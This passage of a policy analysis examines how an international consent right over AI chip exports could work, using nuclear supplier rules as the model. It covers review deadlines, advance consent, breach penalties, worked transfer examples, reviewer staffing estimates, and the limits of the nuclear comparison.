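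BIS also has a deadline of 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. It took an average of 38 days in 2023 and 62 in 2025, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports a survey of exporters in which 56 percent said their waits averaged more than 180 days. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with complaints were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence that some cases run far past the deadline than of how long applications usually take.

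Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that early in 2025 the new administration told licensing officers to suspend all processing for a time. Because sales could not proceed without explicit approval, those to Canada, Japan and Britain had to wait along with everything else. If the rule had instead treated a missed deadline as approval, the same order would have released every risky shipment whose deadline passed during the pause.

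The default when reviewers miss the deadline should therefore depend on the destination. Transfers between members could be approved automatically, because their governments have promised to police the chips, and transfers to anyone else could be blocked. Drafters who dislike both defaults can send overdue cases to ministers with a short second deadline, but they must still specify what happens if the ministers don't answer. The review period should start when the application is complete, and reviewers should be allowed to pause it only once. Otherwise they could avoid the deadline by asking another question.

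### Advance consent

Some buyers order so often that reviewing each order separately would add little. According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, the United Arab Emirates obtained a preliminary agreement in 2025 to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Reviewing those imports in lots of 1,000 would take 500 decisions a year about much the same buyers and sites.

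Advance consent could cover a country, a company or a named site. A site is the easiest to inspect, and a yearly ceiling would stop an approved site from ordering far more chips than it can house. The supplier can also raise the ceiling to reward cooperation. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a country could double its quota by giving the United States certain government assurances, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains.

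A 30-year consent like Japan's would be far too long for chips. If a chip is useful for about four years, a three-year consent would cover most of its life. The operator could apply for renewal after two years, and officials could then check the operator's customer records and the chips' location signals.

### After a breach

The American chip deals with the Gulf states left this question open, at least at first. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* says it was unclear what penalties would apply or what rights the United States would keep over the chips' use. If the deals went badly, the Gulf governments could freeze payments, turn to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips.

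Cutting off future sales is the simplest penalty, and it should work better for chips than for reactor fuel, because a data centre falls behind unless it gets new chips every few years, whereas a country that keeps a supplier's plutonium has it for good. The threat is weaker against a government that plans to break the agreement once it has enough chips. *Mechanisms to Verify* concedes that shared export controls are hard to protect against this. Suppliers should therefore deliver large orders in stages.

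The breach clause should let members punish a trading company without punishing its country. BIS can impose both kinds of penalty under its November rule, including temporary export bans on particular foreign companies. Penalties on the company may be enough if the host government helps to investigate, but members can suspend sales to the whole country if the government protects the company.

Somebody also has to establish that a breach occurred. Neither the accused government nor its accuser should decide this alone, so a reasonable procedure is an inspectors' report followed by a vote that excludes the accused. Finally, the clause should cover chips already in transit. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule exempts some shipments in transit for 30 days, which is fair to traders surprised by a new requirement. After a serious breach, however, members would want such shipments turned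 back.

### Three transfers under three rules

Suppose 30 countries, including the United States, join an agreement under which a panel of members can stop a transfer by majority vote. Three sellers file their papers on 1 March and want to start shipping H100-class chips on 20 March. The first plans to send 200 chips to a university in a member state, and the second 5,000 to a cloud company in an allied member state. The third plans to send 100,000 to a new data centre in a state outside the agreement, in four lots of 25,000, three months apart.

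Under pure notice, the panel only receives information. Under the waiting rule, it has 30 days to object, and an objection blocks the transfer. Under case-by-case consent, it has 60 days to decide, and the transfer is refused if it doesn't respond in that time. Each lot of the largest order needs its own notice or approval.

| Transfer | Pure notice | Notice with a 30-day wait | Case-by-case consent | After delivery |
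|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to a university | Panel can't stop it; ships 20 March | Panel can object until 31 March; otherwise ships 1 April | Panel can refuse or not answer; decision due 30 April | Host government must act on misuse |
| 5,000 to a cloud company | Same | Same | Same | Host government must act, and must also watch who rents the chips |
| 100,000 to a non-member | Panel can't stop any lot | Panel can object to the first lot until 31 March, and to each later lot for 30 days after its notice | Panel can refuse or not answer before each lot | No government in the state is bound to act |

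The exporting government can stop any of the three before shipment under its own licensing law, and the buyer's government can refuse the import. The exporting government would also have to enforce the panel's refusals.

Notice is enough for the university. Its chips cost about $6 million and will sit in a known building, and its government has promised to investigate if they disappear. An official who spent a day on this order would have less time for the other two.

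The waiting period suits the cloud company. In the first half of 2025, American licences for semiconductor exports to allies took an average of 76 days, according to Semiconductor Industry Association data cited by Transport Topics. For 5,000 chips worth $156 million and useful for four years, a 76-day delay uses up about 5 percent of their life, or $8 million. A 30-day wait would cost about $3 million, and much less if the company could file when it ordered the chips rather than when they were ready. The panel would still have time to look up the owners and ask about the customers.

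The non-member's order, worth about $3 billion, needs consent. Thirty days is too short to inspect a site and negotiate promises with a government that has made none, and after delivery the panel can do little except threaten to stop later sales. Delivering the order in four lots helps, because inspectors can count the first 25,000 chips before the panel releases the next lot. The withdrawn US draft took a similar approach. Alper and Nellis report that it would have required government assurances from foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips and could have added visits by US officials for installations of up to 200,000.

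### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose sellers ship 20,000 orders a year. Nobody publishes the real distribution of sizes, so assume that 16,000 orders average 30 chips, 3,000 average 600, 800 average 4,000, and 200 average 30,000. The orders total about 11.5 million chips, and 95 percent of them are for 1,700 chips or fewer.

The time per case is also uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Simple Network Application Process and Multipurpose Application Form* assumes 45 minutes of a licensing officer's time for each of 78,360 filings a year. That estimate is low for a chip order because the filings include simple notices and requests to classify goods.

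Dividing staff hours by applications gives a high estimate of the time BIS needs for each licence application. GAO reports that the part of BIS that handles licensing had 218 funded positions in 2024, and that BIS processed 37,943 applications in 2023. If each person works 1,800 hours a year, that is about 10 hours per application. This overstates the time BIS needs, because the same staff also write regulations, but it leaves out reviewers in other departments.

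| Consent needed for orders of | Cases a year | Hours at 45 minutes each | Hours at 10 hours each | Share of chips reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any size | 20,000 | 15,000 | 200,000 | 100% |
| More than 200 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 40,000 | 96% |
| More than 1,700 | 1,000 | 750 | 10,000 | 80% |
| More than 10,000 | 200 | 150 | 2,000 | 52% |

Using the high figure, reviewing every order would take 111 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only orders above 1,700 chips would take six and still cover four fifths of the chips. These large orders should get more than 10 hours of review each, but even at 40 hours, all 1,000 of them would need only 22 reviewers.

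These totals are based on one office reading each file. If seven governments each did their own review, as in the Iran procurement channel, 200,000 hours would become 1.4 million. A shared staff that prepares one assessment for all members would avoid most of the additional hours.

The body would also need reports on orders below the threshold so that it can catch buyers who split their orders. A registry can collect these reports without delaying trade. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry in which chipmakers and suppliers report production and sales to an international body.

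### Objections to a consent right over chips

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and that none of its ingredients is as easy to withhold as plutonium. Chips come closest, but people already smuggle them, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues reply that AI chips are "expensive and specialized" and that frontier development needs thousands of them.

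The reply holds for today's data centre chips, which are far from mass-market goods, but it will probably weaken. Scher and colleagues themselves expect models trained with a given amount of computing to become more capable each year. An agreement aimed at dangerous capabilities would therefore have to keep lowering its threshold, and would eventually cover machines that ordinary businesses own. Rapid obsolescence makes delay costly for honest buyers, but it also means that smuggled chips lose their value within a few years.

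Another complaint is that such rules give Washington too much power over other countries. Harithas (2025) called it "naive" to think that countries in the second tier of the AI Diffusion Rule would accept depending on Washington's goodwill. He expected them to seek a place in the first tier, move closer to China or act as a bloc. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the March 2026 draft could help counter diversion to China, but he told Reuters that its worldwide reach raised concerns that Washington wanted leverage over allies.

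*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to cement US dominance. They think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible only later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and both gained from limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

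A supplier can answer part of the complaint by publishing its tests, giving reasons for refusals and letting an outside panel review its refusals. Buyers would then depend less on the supplier's discretion, though they would still need its consent. The complaint seems right to me when one government can use a consent right for any purpose, such as winning trade concessions.

A consent right based on American technology does not cover Chinese-made chips unless China joins the agreement. Horowitz and Kahn add that export controls encourage substitutes, so they delay the spread of a technology but don't stop it. For now, foreign chips still matter to China. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated in March that the new US policy could permit exports of up to a million chips to China. That would give Chinese AI laboratories about four times as much computing power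 as China's own factories could add this year. The estimate doesn't show how long foreign chips will remain important. A drafter should assume that the consent right will lose force within years and use it to obtain something more durable, such as Chinese membership.

A body whose members have vetoes can also deadlock, as the Iraq sanctions committee often did. Scher and colleagues would require agreement from only a small number of governments so that the body can respond quickly. That would speed up decisions, but even two hostile governments can block each other. Majority voting is a better remedy if the large powers will accept it. If they insist on vetoes, the default outcome of a deadlock becomes crucial. It should allow transfers between members and block transfers to non-members.

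### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear rules rest on a quantity that physics largely fixes. Roughly eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb, and that will still be true in 2050. No number of chips marks a similarly fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they chose a low threshold. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the value of AI to a state rises gradually with performance, whereas even an old and crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position at once. A chip agreement therefore needs an easy way to revise its numbers, which a nuclear agreement can mostly do without.

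Civil and military uses are also harder to tell apart for AI chips than for nuclear technology. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that a country can run nuclear reactors without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium, and contrasts this with AI. Its claim that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose is too strong, since France uses reprocessing to make reactor fuel. Still, a reprocessing plant is an unusual find for an inspector, while a data centre that trains a weapons model can look exactly like one that trains a translation model.

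Chips are also harder to detect because, as Sastry and colleagues point out in work Hatz reviews, they emit no radiation. Baker, whom Hatz also reviews, is more hopeful and thinks governments could make verification a problem like one they have handled before if they concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early. That optimism leaves open the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that gave nuclear suppliers most of their trouble. *How to Catch a GPU* sets those problems aside and analyses technical feasibility.

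The most serious difference is that a model trained on the chips can be copied. If B sends plutonium to C, B no longer has it, and C can't make more without a reactor. But a developer can send a model's weights abroad in an afternoon and keep a copy. A transfer rule for chips would still limit how many copies C could run, but it couldn't get the model back. Vermeer (2024) suggests in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Training a frontier model fits that description today, but a finished model that runs on a few rented servers fits it much less well.
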